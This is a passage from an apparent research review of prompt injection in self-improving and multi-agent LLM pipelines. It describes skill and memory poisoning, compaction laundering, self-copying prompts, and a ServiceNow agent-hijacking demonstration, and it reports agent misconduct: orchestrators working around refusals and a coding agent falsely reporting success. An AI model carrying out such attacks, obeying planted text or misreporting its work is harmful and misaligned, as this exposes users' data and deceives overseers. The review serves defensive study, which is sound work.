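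Repetition made the attack much more reliable in a smaller SkillClaw test. One planted record put harmful text in the skill file in 5 of 25 trials, two records did so in 21, and three did so in all 25. A system that learns from experience should ignore one-off events and keep repeated patterns, so an attacker who supplies a pattern is using the system as intended. However, the test did not measure whether an agent would act on the harmful text, and SkillClaw ran without its optional quality checks.

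Another team had far less success with this attack. *SkillPoison* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested it and an earlier attack, *SkillJack* (2026), on Trace2Skill and a third system. Only three of the 36 attempts put the complete behaviour into a skill, all using SkillJack, and the systems rejected 24 as unsafe. Differences in the models and the planted behaviours may explain the gap, but the high success rates clearly don't apply everywhere.

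Zhang and colleagues then designed an attack that uses only genuine successes. The attacker selects tasks where a particular habit helped and attaches notes crediting the success to it. The agent may then write a skill that applies the habit everywhere. With 15 such records, the attack success rate ranged from 18 to 96 per cent, depending on the task and system. In the most successful case, the agent's overall accuracy fell from 79 to 4 per cent. Ordinary accuracy tests would probably catch such a large drop, though they would miss Koh and colleagues' backdoor.

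Agents can also spread a malicious skill by copying it, because coding agents often write new tools by imitating ones in a shared library. In *EVOMAL*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) planted tools containing malicious code and a comment that encouraged copying. Across six models, the agents saved new tools with the same code on 20 to 42 per cent of tasks. Removing the planted tools did not stop three of the models from producing infected tools, because the agents' own copies remained in the library. One of these models did so on 68 per cent of tasks in the fifth round. A fixed instruction against such copying reduced the rate to at most 6.7 per cent, with no significant loss in completed tasks, but models may vary in how well they follow it.

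It seems harder to make an agent rewrite its main instructions directly. In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) tried to use outside text to make Claude Code and Codex overwrite files such as `CLAUDE.md` and `AGENTS.md`, but simple attempts failed. They then planted rules in the workspace files themselves. Claude Opus 4.7 never followed a rule to expose a private key, but in nine of ten trials it followed one to install a software package with known flaws. It also tended to leave malicious rules in place even after warning the user about them, so a weaker model could follow them later. GPT-5.2 did not install the package, but it moved the rule into `AGENTS.md`, the most trusted file in the workspace. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.

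Some of these problems can arise without an attacker. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found that agents could become less safe by learning from their own experience, and that the remedies tested did not fully restore their earlier behaviour.

### Checking a revision before using it

The simplest defence tested against fake scores is Zhao and colleagues' boundary markers, which are tags placed around each query. The tags helped the optimizer distinguish a customer's text from real feedback, and they reduced the change in attack success rate from 0.23 to 0.07 without lowering the average helpfulness score. But the tags are also text, as they are when a model handles a live request, and Zhao and colleagues did not report a test against an attacker who knew about them.

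They also suggest using several independent scores and investigating disagreements, but leave this for future work. Independence would matter because two scoring models that both read the customer's text might accept the same fake rating. A scoring model must also be competent, meaning that its scores separate right answers from wrong ones. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, propose checking this before relying on the model. With *k* possible answers, its competence must exceed 1/*k*, the level expected from guessing. Passing that check would not show that the model can resist an attacker.

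Some evidence supports held-out safety tests, which use cases that the optimizer did not use to write the prompt. In *Safe Personal RSI*, the Kicker Research Team (2026) evaluated changes to the instructions of a personal health assistant. Their procedure tested each new version for usefulness and for violations such as unauthorised disclosure, and kept the old version if the new one failed. It rejected 20 of 21 attempts to adopt two deliberately risky changes. On one model, Qwen3-14B, adopting the changes without these checks would have raised violations from 21 in 140 attacks to 39 or 55.

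The procedure could also repair a bad change. On GPT-5.6 Luna, a repaired prompt reduced violations from 9 in 84 attacks to none, but so did a general rule the team had written by hand. The team developed both the assistant and the test and already knew the types of attack. Only some of the cases were fully separate from the update process. A backdoor would also pass such tests unless one of the cases included its trigger.

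Repeated use weakens a held-out test too. If an optimizer tries many prompts and keeps the one with the best validation score, that score is partly luck. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) therefore recommends a separate set of cases for the final check. For the shop, these would be refund cases that staff wrote and that neither customers nor the optimizer could see.

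Another approach is to check where a lesson came from. In *When Experience Becomes Instruction*, a trial rule accepted a pattern only if at least three users supported it and no single source dominated. In one test, the rule blocked all 25 malicious updates and accepted the only legitimate one, but one case is too few to show how often it would block useful lessons. An attacker with several convincing accounts might also get past it.

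Koh and colleagues suggest testing each edit separately, so that a malicious edit can't be accepted along with a useful one. They did not evaluate this as a defence, but they did show that removing the malicious rule eliminated the backdoor without changing accuracy on ordinary questions. A version history that recorded which examples led to each edit would help a developer find and remove such a rule. Restoring one file is not enough if agents have already copied the rule elsewhere. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 683 papers in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* and found little evidence on how to repair these later copies.

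Human review before deployment is still mostly a proposal. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends testing new skills in isolation and having a person approve them before they enter the main library. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) adds releasing them gradually and automatically restoring the previous version if safety metrics get worse. Review is at least practical for short files. The poisoned skills in Koh and colleagues' main test were 629 to 1,562 words long, and the malicious rules were in plain English. But they looked like instructions for a verification procedure, and a reviewer who did not know where they came from might have approved them.

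Restoring an earlier version of a prompt also can't undo what an agent has already done. If the shop went back to last week's prompt, the agent would stop approving refunds under the bad rule, but the shop would still have to recover the money it had paid out.

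## How an injection passes from one model call to the next

In the refund pipeline, the decider sees only the summariser's version of the ticket. Suppose a customer ends a complaint about a kettle with a paragraph, written like a head-office notice, saying that the shop now refunds kettles without checking the order. The summariser may leave the paragraph out because it isn't part of the complaint. It may keep the claim and its source, writing that the customer mentioned a change in the refund policy. Or it may write only that the refund policy has changed, and then nothing in the summary shows the decider that the claim came from a customer.

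### What happens to a claim in a summary

Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, measured how often each of these happens when models write notes for long-term memory. They wrote 350 pairs of conversation histories. In one history of each pair, the user stated a fact or preference. In the other, the same claim came from a source with no right to decide the matter, such as an outside document or the assistant's own suggestion. Seven models then turned the histories into notes using seven sets of instructions, most adapted from real memory systems.

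On average, the models left out 74 per cent of the unauthorised claims, kept 8 per cent within their proper limits, and stored the other 18 per cent as if the source had more authority than it did. Most of the safety therefore came from leaving claims out, and more than two-thirds of the claims that were stored had gained authority. GPT-5.5 had the lowest average rate of this error, at 5 per cent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro the highest, at 30 per cent. But GPT-5.5 also left out 45 per cent of the facts that the user had actually stated.

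An attacker can try to write text that looks worth keeping. When Zhan and colleagues marked unauthorised claims as something to keep, the models kept 84 per cent of them and treated 56 per cent as having more authority than they did. Adding an instruction to record who made each claim, and whether the user had endorsed it, reduced the 56 per cent to 10 per cent, while the models kept about as many claims. The summariser's instructions can therefore make a large difference, at least when the claims aren't written to defeat them.

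Newer models are good at spotting instructions in the text they summarise. In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) planted an attacker's account number or address in simulated banking, office and travel tasks. When the planted detail came with an instruction, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5 marked it as suspicious in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept it. When it came as plain data, such as a notice stating an account number, they mostly did not. In another test, the user asked what a document said and later asked the agent to act on it. A program that worked out the agent's permissions from the summary then included the attacker's account or address in 55 of 80 cases when it was planted as plain data, compared with 9 of 79 when it came with an instruction.

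Fei and colleagues also proved a limit on any process that has only the text to go on. Let *p*<sub>L</sub> be the probability that the process acts on a record from a legitimate source, and *p*<sub>A</sub> the probability that it acts on an attacker's imitation. Then

*p*<sub>L</sub> − *p*<sub>A</sub> ≤ TV(*P*<sub>L</sub>, *P*<sub>A</sub>)

where *P*<sub>L</sub> and *P*<sub>A</sub> are the probability distributions of the text in the two cases. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. If an attacker's notice is just like a real landlord's, the distance is zero and the process must accept both equally often. A cleverer summariser wouldn't help. A reliable record of who wrote the notice could, because the text itself doesn't contain that information.

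### Summaries that agents write for themselves

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent that works for hours runs out of room. In a process called compaction, its software has a model summarise the conversation, discards most of the original and continues from the summary. OpenAI's compaction prompt for Codex, which *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces, lists "constraints, or user preferences" among the things to include. A planted rule can look just like a constraint, so a summariser that follows the prompt correctly may keep it.

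In *Compaction Laundering*, Dabirsiaghi (2026) compared how nine coding agents summarise conversations. Five of the agents first join the whole conversation into one string, with a written label in front of each message. They do not alter labels that appear inside a file or web page, so an outsider can write a line that looks like a message from the user. The summary recorded such a line as the user's own instruction in 13 to 15 of the 15 tests on each of these agents. The other four agents give the summariser a list of messages with a separate field for each role, and the attack failed in all 15 tests on each.

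The attack's success depended mostly on the forged label. On pi, one of the vulnerable agents, the planted words succeeded 87 per cent of the time with the label and 6 per cent without it. Escaping these labels can help because the software has only a few to neutralise.

A summary can re-enter the conversation in the user's role even if the summariser received its input in separate roles. Fei and colleagues recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex, and each time the software put the summary back as a user message. Codex was one of the four agents that resisted Dabirsiaghi's attack, but any injected text its summariser keeps still returns in the user's role. Much then depends on how that text is worded in the summary. In 20 live Claude Code sessions with a planted instruction, the summary kept the attacker's account number 19 times, but recorded it as part of an instruction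 that the agent had declined.

A forged line can survive in a summary without leading to any action. In Dabirsiaghi's tests of pi with GPT-5.6 Terra, the line entered the summary at every conversation length. The agent ran the attacker's command in all five runs at about 26,000 tokens, but in only two of five at about 263,000. A genuine user message had the same effect as the forged line at each length, so the agent was probably more cautious about the command in longer conversations and had not detected the forgery. Over five rounds of summarising, the planted claim persisted wherever it had survived the first.

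Compaction can also undo an agent's refusal. In a live test of pi, the agent inspected the attacker's script and refused to run it. After compaction, it ran the script in three of six sessions with the forged line and in none of five without it. In one of those three, the summary still contained the agent's security concerns, followed by a statement that the user had now approved the script.

False permissions can arise without an attacker. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, summarise their unfinished work for the next run. On fresh tasks, 0.1 and 1.3 per cent of their summaries contained a permission that contradicted the record. Replacing the sentences containing these permissions with neutral filler reduced unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 in 120 runs, and from 17 to 11 in a later set of 48. Chu decided to pool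 the first set only after seeing the results, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

### Memory and later runs

A compacted summary is usually used within one long session, but agents can also save text for later sessions. If the shop's summariser writes notes in each customer's file, a note about a special refund arrangement will still be there next month, when nobody is looking at the ticket it came from.

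Saving text to memory can change its apparent source, just as summarising can. In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) give the example of a web page that recommends resuming a certain workflow, which the agent then stores as the user's own. They tested older open models on simulated banking, travel and office tasks. In at least 96 per cent of attacks, the models rewrote outside text so that it looked like the user's own history. Fewer attacks led to an unauthorised action (49 per cent with Qwen2.5-14B).

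*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways for text to get into an agent's memory. The agent may follow an instruction in the text to save it, follow a standing instruction to save useful facts, write to the memory store during compaction, or turn a finished task into a skill. The paper also compares two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running on the open model GPT-OSS-120B. In one attack, the planted text included an instruction to save it once the user gave an ordinary reply, such as "yes".

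OpenClaw saved the text in 68 per cent of tests and Hermes in 76 per cent. When the text had been saved, it influenced OpenClaw in a later session in 14 per cent of cases and Hermes in 93 per cent. Multiplying the two rates gives an overall success rate of about 9 per cent for OpenClaw and 70 per cent for Hermes. Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to retrieval, because Hermes loads its memory into the prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw consults its memory only when it runs a search.

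Once an agent retrieves false authority from memory, even a careful model may do little to prevent unauthorised actions. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) describes replaying the same requests with false memories and then with corrected ones. The acting model, following the evidence it had, took unauthorised actions in 99 per cent of trials with the false memories and in 1 of 390 with the corrected ones.

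Zhan and colleagues had better results when they stored each memory with a label giving its source. In a test that ran from the original conversation to the final action, the labels reduced unauthorised actions from 16.9 per cent to none, while success on legitimate tasks stayed at about 40 per cent. The attacker must not be able to influence the label. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) proposes that software set it according to the channel through which the text arrived, never according to the text's content.

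### "Unvalidated Trust"

Schwarz (2025) claims in *Unvalidated Trust* that parts of a pipeline accept one another's output without checking where it came from. The paper sorts 41 risk patterns by mechanism. In some, a model decodes or infers an instruction from indirect text, and a later step treats the result as authorised. In others, an instruction stays in the conversation and takes effect several turns later. Schwarz recommends that systems treat any decoded or transformed text as untrusted until they have classified it again.

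Schwarz's experiments provide only limited evidence about pipelines. In August and September 2025, Schwarz sent text to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a small local model, with no tools connected and nothing executed. These tests can show how one model responds to disguised or indirect requests, but not how text passes between separate components. The larger models also have successors now. The 2026 studies of Claude Code, Codex, pi, OpenClaw and Hermes did follow text between components and support Schwarz's central idea, but they used different tests, so they do not replicate the 41 patterns.

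### Following a marker through the stages

A final success rate doesn't show where an attack stopped. If the refund decider doesn't follow a false policy notice, the summariser may have removed the notice, or the decider may have received and rejected it. In *Kill-Chain Canaries*, Wang (2026) separated these possibilities by putting a unique random marker, called a canary, in each malicious instruction and logging where the marker appeared.

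In the main two-agent test, the first agent fetched a web page and saved a summary in shared memory. The second agent read the summary and emailed a report. The planted instruction was to send a report to the attacker as well. Wang recorded four stages: exposure, when the marker reached the first agent; storage, when it entered memory; relay, when the second agent read it; and execution, when it appeared in an outgoing report.

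The whole study had 950 runs on five models. Of these, 764 used text and 186 used PDFs or other media. The text runs comprised 428 attacks without a defence, 80 attacks with one, and 256 runs with no attack. Newer models have since succeeded all five. These are the results of the two-agent test without a defence:

| Model | Exposed | Stored | Relayed | Executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 of 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
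| DeepSeek Chat v3 | 8 of 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 of 20 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every model that stopped an attack did so when the first agent wrote its summary. Once the marker was in memory, the second agent always acted on it.

The marker check would miss an injection if a summariser dropped the random string but repeated the false claim in its own words. Wang describes the Claude summaries as clean, but the zeros in the table show only that the marker had disappeared. Some of the study's totals are also inconsistent. The results by channel add up to 412 undefended attacks instead of 428, and Wang reports inspecting all 22 compromised text runs, although the published rates imply about 53.

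### When stage rates can be multiplied

The probability that an attack gets all the way through is the product of its chances at each stage, given that it survived the one before:

P(executed) = P(exposed) × P(stored | exposed) × P(relayed | stored) × P(executed | relayed)

The vertical bar means "given that". For GPT-5-mini, the marker reached the first agent in all 20 runs and memory in 3 of them. The second agent read it in all 3 of those and acted on it in all 3:

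1 × 0.15 × 1 × 1 = 0.15

Wang reports 15 per cent for storage, relay and execution alike, because each figure is a share of all 20 runs. The success rate for the whole chain is therefore also 15 per cent. Multiplying the three figures would give about 0.3 per cent, because it would count the same losses three times. The 15 per cent estimate is imprecise, since three successes in 20 runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 5 to 36 per cent. The rates of relay after storage and execution after relay rest on only three runs.

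Success rates from separate tests can't reliably be multiplied to predict how a pipeline will behave, because the chance of success at one stage depends on what the previous stage passed on. In Wang's PDF tests, when GPT-4o-mini filled both roles, the second agent read the planted instruction in all three runs but never acted on it. When DeepSeek filled both roles, the first agent stored the instruction all three times. Multiplying DeepSeek's storage rate by GPT-4o-mini's execution rate gives a predicted success rate of zero for a pipeline in which DeepSeek writes and GPT-4o-mini reads, but the attack succeeded in all three runs of that pipeline. Wang suggests that DeepSeek copied the instruction word for word, whereas GPT-4o-mini had paraphrased it into something weaker.

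Mixing different attacks causes a similar error. For example, half the attacks on the shop might be crude and half subtle, with the summariser and the decider each letting through 10 per cent of the crude ones and 90 per cent of the subtle ones. Tested separately on the full mixture, each component would let through 50 per cent, and multiplying those rates would give 25 per cent overall. The true rate is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.41, or 41 per cent, because most attacks that get past the summariser are subtle ones, which usually get past the decider too. Dash and colleagues' two rates could be multiplied because they measured the second only on cases that had passed the first stage.

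### The same model on different channels

Wang tried four ways of delivering the instruction. Besides the web page relayed through memory, there was a record placed in memory before the run, a tool result that the acting agent received directly, and an instruction to obtain extra privileges first. The table gives successful attacks without a defence:

| Model | Record already in memory | Relay through memory | Tool result | Extra privileges |
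|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 12 of 12 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 28 |
| DeepSeek Chat v3 | 0 of 24 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 1 of 28 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 36 | 3 of 20 | 0 of 36 | 1 of 36 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

DeepSeek's rate went from 0 to 100 per cent depending on the channel, so testing only one channel would have been badly misleading. Wang tentatively suggests that DeepSeek gives less weight to stored records than to live tool results. But in the relay test, the second DeepSeek agent also read the instruction from memory, and it followed the instruction all eight times. The wording or the surrounding task may matter more than the channel. Wang attributes the low rates in the last column to a clumsy, openly hostile instruction, so they don't show that a better one would fail.

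The attacks were also easy to miss for anyone who checked only whether the supervisor had received the report. A compromised agent usually sent the legitimate report as well, and GPT-4o-mini completed its proper task in 90 per cent of attacked runs.

### Why the four defences failed

Wang tested four defences on GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek. The first scanned text for suspicious keywords before an agent saved it to memory. The second used another model to check outgoing tool requests. The third put tags around outside text, and the fourth combined all three. Every attack in the relay and tool-result tests still succeeded. The tags also reduced GPT-4o-mini's success at its proper task from 63 to 50 per cent.

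According to Wang, each defence guarded a channel that the attack did not use. The checking model examined what the agent sent out, but the injection came in with a tool's result. The keyword filter examined only what agents wrote, so it could not catch a record that was in memory before the run began. The tags were for documents, but the injection arrived in a tool result.

This explains the checking model's failure well, since that model also failed on PDFs, but it is less convincing for the other two defences. Wang describes the tags as wrapping tool results, so they seem to have covered the right channel and still failed. The keyword filter should have had a chance to stop the attacks in the relay test, where the first agent wrote its summary to memory, but they all got through. The same filter stopped all 12 of the PDF attacks it faced, and Wang does not explain the difference. The sample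 sizes are also unclear, because eight runs for every combination of model, channel and defence would make 128 defended attacks, but the study lists only 80.

A designer should still check that a defence examines the channel an attack would use. In the shop's case, a filter on incoming tickets would miss a false note already in the customer's file.

### Where to put a resistant model

Wang's boldest recommendation is to put a resistant model wherever one agent writes text for another to read. The relay test provides reasonable support for part of this. In 40 runs, the marker never got past either Claude model into memory, though the instructions tested were undisguised.

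The further claim that such a model protects the pipeline only when it is the writer is based on PDF tests with three runs for each combination. When Claude Haiku wrote and GPT-4o-mini read, no attack succeeded. When the roles were reversed, two of the three did. Even if the order made no difference, two successes in six runs would both occur with the same order 40% of the time.

The text results are also evidence against it. When the poisoned record was already in memory, the two Claude models read it and ignored the instruction in all 40 runs, so they could resist as readers too. Claude Haiku may have done worse in the PDF test because GPT-4o-mini had rewritten the instruction, but three runs are too few to tell. A resistant writer would probably also help less against plain data, which the newer models in Fei and colleagues' tests often passed on without a warning.

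### Prompts that copy themselves

If an injected instruction can pass from one model call to the next, an attacker can write it so that it keeps spreading. Morris II, a demonstration from March 2024, did this with email assistants that look up old messages when they draft new ones. A malicious email entered the recipient's mail store. When the assistant later retrieved the email, its text made the assistant include a copy in an outgoing message, which then entered another person's mail store. In October 2024, a demonstration called Prompt Infection passed instructions directly between the agents of one system.

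Later versions use files that agents load automatically. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes an attack that gets an agent to write the malicious text into its own `AGENTS.md` file. From then on, the agent sends the text to other agents in shared channels. When a model has to rewrite the text, each copy differs, so the copies are harder to find with an exact-phrase search. They also lose some of their meaning, which limits how far they spread.

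A self-copying prompt keeps spreading only if each infected agent infects more than one other on average. If an agent sends the text to *n* others and each copy takes hold with probability *p*, the average is *n* × *p*. With *p* at 0.15, each agent would have to send the text to at least seven others. This assumes that *p* stays the same with each copy, which it won't if the text loses meaning as it is copied.

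### The stages of promptware

Schneier and colleagues call prompts that behave like malicious software "promptware" and divide promptware attacks into seven stages. Hostile text enters the model's input (initial access) and overcomes the model's safety training (privilege escalation). It may use the model to find out what the system can reach (reconnaissance), remain in stored data (persistence) and fetch new instructions from outside (command and control). It may also spread to other agents or users (lateral movement) before it does the intended harm (actions on objective). Attackers can skip or combine stages, though lasting remote control requires persistence.

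Their review covers 36 incidents and demonstrations from February 2023 to January 2026. According to the abstract, at least 21 of these went through four or more stages. The introduction gives the number as 15, but the paper's table supports the higher number. Attacks in 2023 had two or three stages, and some later ones had five. This trend may partly reflect what researchers were trying to prove, because the team chose prominent cases and many of them were researchers' demonstrations.

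Schneier and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of persistence, much as OpenClaw differs from Hermes. Text in an old email or document has an effect only when a search retrieves it, as in Morris II, while text in an assistant's long-term memory can enter every conversation. In October 2024, a demonstration against ChatGPT stored an instruction in its long-term memory to keep checking a GitHub page for new commands, so the attacker could change what the assistant did without another injection.

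## How injected text changes which agent acts

The shop's refund pipeline always runs its components in the same order, so a false notice in a ticket can change the decision but not which components run. If the shop replaced the fixed order with a model acting as orchestrator, a ticket could also influence which agent handles it, and it might reach one that can change customers' accounts.

### Content and status reports

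*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) describes how injected text changes which agent acts. It separates the data that agents exchange, such as the text of a web page, from metadata such as error messages, status reports and progress notes. An orchestrator relies on the metadata to choose its next step. If one agent returns an error because it can't open a file, the orchestrator may call another agent to try. Some orchestrators also keep a written list of what they have done and what remains.

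Both kinds of information arrive as text, often in the same message. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks to see a file, and a file-reading agent opens it. The file contains a fake security error, stating that the user has no permission to view the file and must run it as a program instead, followed by malicious code. The agent passes all this to the orchestrator, which asks a code-running agent to run the file. The first agent had read the file successfully, and the "error" was part of the file's contents.

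Triedman and colleagues call this control-flow hijacking. They distinguish it from prompt injection because it targets the coordination between agents rather than one agent's behaviour, but it is still a kind of prompt injection under the usual, broader definition. The fake error contained both a false report and an order to run the file.

### A ticket that recruited a second agent

In November 2025, The Hacker News (2025) reported a demonstration on ServiceNow, a platform that companies use to handle IT requests. Aaron Costello, then a researcher at the security company AppOmni, had found that its Now Assist agents could find and call one another without anyone placing them in the same workflow. The attack went like this:

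1. Costello deployed several of ServiceNow's agents where only an administrator could use them. One could read and categorise tickets. Another could read, create and update many kinds of record.
2. A user who could create tickets, but not read other people's, opened one. Its description told any agent reading it to copy the text of a confidential ticket into this one first, and to find another agent if it couldn't do so itself.
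3. The administrator had the first agent work on the new ticket.
4. The system brought in the record-management agent, and the confidential text ended up in the attacker's ticket.
5. The attacker opened their own ticket and read it.

ServiceNow's prompt-injection protection was on throughout, and its access rules kept the attacker from opening the confidential ticket. But by default the agents ran with the permissions of the person who started the conversation, in this case the administrator. This made them confused deputies, because they used the administrator's authority to carry out the attacker's request. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user the administrator role and to email records out of the company.

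### The attack as a changed path

Triedman and colleagues represent a system as a directed graph (*A*, *C*). The points *A* = {*A*<sub>1</sub>, …, *A*<sub>n</sub>} are the agents, and the arrows *C* show which agents can pass control to which others. A run is a sequence of actions, each leading to the next through one of these arrows. An attack is an input, *d*′, that replaces the rest of the sequence once an agent has processed it:

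first action → … → an agent reads *d*′ → the attacker's actions

In Costello's case, *d*′ is the attacker's ticket. Let T be the agent that categorises tickets and R the one that manages records. A normal run would be:

T reads the ticket → T categorises the ticket

The hijacked run is:

T reads the ticket → R puts the confidential text in the ticket → T categorises the ticket

The two runs are identical until T has read the ticket, so checking the administrator's request beforehand would not reveal the attack. The attack also needs a route from T to R, either directly or through the orchestrator. Without one, the ticket could still mislead T, but it couldn't trigger R's tools.

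The hijacked run includes the last step because the planted text allowed the agent to resume its original task. In the formal definition, the redirection lasts until the end of the run, but an attacker has good reason to let the agent finish the original task, since the administrator may then suspect nothing.

### ServiceNow's reply

ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended, and it clarified its documentation. Three defaults made the attack possible: the underlying model supported agent discovery, agents deployed to the same channel automatically joined the same team, and the system marked each published agent as discoverable. Customers can change these settings, as ServiceNow said, but a customer who kept the defaults could connect T to R without deciding to.

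Costello recommends small teams, monitoring, and a supervised mode in which a person approves each action by a tool that can change records or send email. Another setting, off by default, can force supervised tools to run without approval, and Costello advises leaving it off. AppOmni has a commercial interest, since on 19 November 2025 it announced AgentGuard, a product that monitors ServiceNow's agents and blocks suspicious behaviour (AppOmni, 2025). ServiceNow's confirmation makes the demonstration credible, but it is not evidence that the product works.

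A controlled experiment in *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how often such attacks succeed. The system had an orchestrator, a database agent and an agent that sends email. Only privileged users could reach the private records. The attacker planted text in a public table and waited for a privileged user to ask an ordinary question. If the attack worked, the database agent fetched the private records and got the orchestrator to have the email agent send them to the attacker.

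When the attacker didn't know how the database was organised, GPT-4.1 mini leaked the records about once in 7 to 9 questions, GPT-4.1 leaked them about once in 34 to 56, and Claude Sonnet 4 never did. In a variant closer to Costello's, where the attack copied the records into a public table, even Claude Sonnet 4 failed about once in 78 to 500 questions. All these models have successors. A low rate can still matter in a heavily used system. Naik and colleagues point out that one leak per 500 questions could expose a company of 100 people within five days.

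Authority can also pass from one agent to another through the wording of a request, because an agent often treats its caller as its user. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* with GPT-5.2 and three agents, each designed to keep untrusted data out of its plan. The database agent and the orchestrator kept to their plans despite an instruction planted in the database, but the orchestrator included the database's text in its request to the notification agent. The notification agent also worked as designed, but it took the planted instruction for part of its user's request and emailed job applicants' details to an outsider.

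### Tests on AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT

Triedman and colleagues tested three open-source frameworks for building multi-agent systems. In the main test, a user asked the system to look at a web page. A fake error on the page led the system to download a file and run code that would give the attacker remote control of the computer. The team used three styles of error message and two wordings of the user's request, and ran each combination ten times. The table gives attack success rates in per cent:

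| System | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Mean of these rates | Average in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58 | 88 | 88 | 33 | 67 | 58 |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65 | 98 | 78 | 38 | 70 | 64 |
| AutoGen, round robin | 73 | 100 | 73 | 60 | 77 | 58 |
| CrewAI | 62 | 43 | not tested | not tested | 53 | 53 |
| MetaGPT | 90 | 88 | 14 | 2 | 49 | 45 |

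The paper's averages run from 45 to 64 per cent, but the rates for individual models imply a range of about 49 to 77 per cent. The three AutoGen averages match the results of a separate test with local files, so the two sets were probably swapped.

Three older prompt-injection templates succeeded at most 1 per cent of the time on the four systems where the paper gives a result. Some used familiar phrases, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions. A test using only well-known wordings would therefore have made these systems look almost perfectly safe, without showing that they resisted prompt injection in general.

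The attack also worked when the page held only a screenshot of the message. Its average success rates against AutoGen were then between 27 and 36 per cent.

### When individual agents refused

GPT-4o never ran the malicious code when a user asked for it directly, and it refused outright 72 per cent of the time. Yet systems built on GPT-4o ran such code in 58 to 90 per cent of the web-page attacks. Part of the reason is that the code-running agent receives a request from its own orchestrator to run a file that the user wants to see, rather than a stranger's request to take over a computer.

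An orchestrator may also treat a refusal as another obstacle to work around. In one CrewAI run, it decided that running the file might be unsafe and made a harmless dummy file to practise on. The dummy wasn't what the user had asked for, so the system then ran the original file. In an AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code. The file-reading agent then wrote some itself, with a comment warning against running it, and the code-running agent ran it anyway.

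In several other CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and wrote warnings into it, but reported to the orchestrator that its task had succeeded. The orchestrator acted on that report. These cases come from the experiment's logs, so they show how a refusal can fail but not how often. Stopping the whole task whenever an agent refuses on safety grounds would have helped in the AutoGen run, but not in these CrewAI runs, where the coding agent reported success.

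### Results with newer models

OpenAI and Google have since replaced all four models in those tests, and some newer models resist standard attacks much better. Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted an existing set of prompt injections to an orchestrator with specialised agents, and ran 949 attacks on each model. Without added defences, attacks succeeded 36.1 per cent of the time on GPT-4.1 and 24.6 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 1.5 per cent on Claude Fable 5 and never on GPT-5.5. The researchers caution that attacks tailored to a particular model might succeed more often. Fable 5 also refused 52 of 97 ordinary tasks when not under attack, which may have lowered its attack success rate.

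Attacks that imitate a technical problem did better in Malla and Siby's *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026). A user asked a CrewAI system to buy a product and to look online for a fix if anything went wrong. The checkout page returned an error. A planted forum post then gave a "fix" that involved uploading the user's session data, including login tokens, to the attacker's site. In the team version, a shopping agent passed the problem to a research agent, which passed the upload to a file-handling agent. A single agent with the same tools did the whole job in the other version. The attack success rates, from 36 runs each, were:

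| Model | Single agent | Team of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58% | 67% |

The team did worse on three of the four models, most of all on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Malla and Siby suggest that splitting the work deprives each agent of the context it would need to notice the attack. For example, when the file-handling agent uploaded the data, it no longer had the context showing that the file was sensitive. The team did better on GPT-5.2, but perhaps because of mistakes rather than greater care. In 22 of the 26 failed attacks on the GPT teams, an agent had wrongly concluded that it lacked a tool, an error that would also have disrupted a legitimate task.

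Malla and Siby also designed an attack that can't work on a single agent. Two web pages caused a shopping agent and a research agent to pass a job back and forth until the system crashed. This happened in all 12 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 10 of 12 with GPT-5.2 and 7 of 12 with GPT-5.4, but in none with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Adding safety instructions reduced the crashes to 1 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only to 8 with GPT-5.2 and 5 with GPT-5.4.

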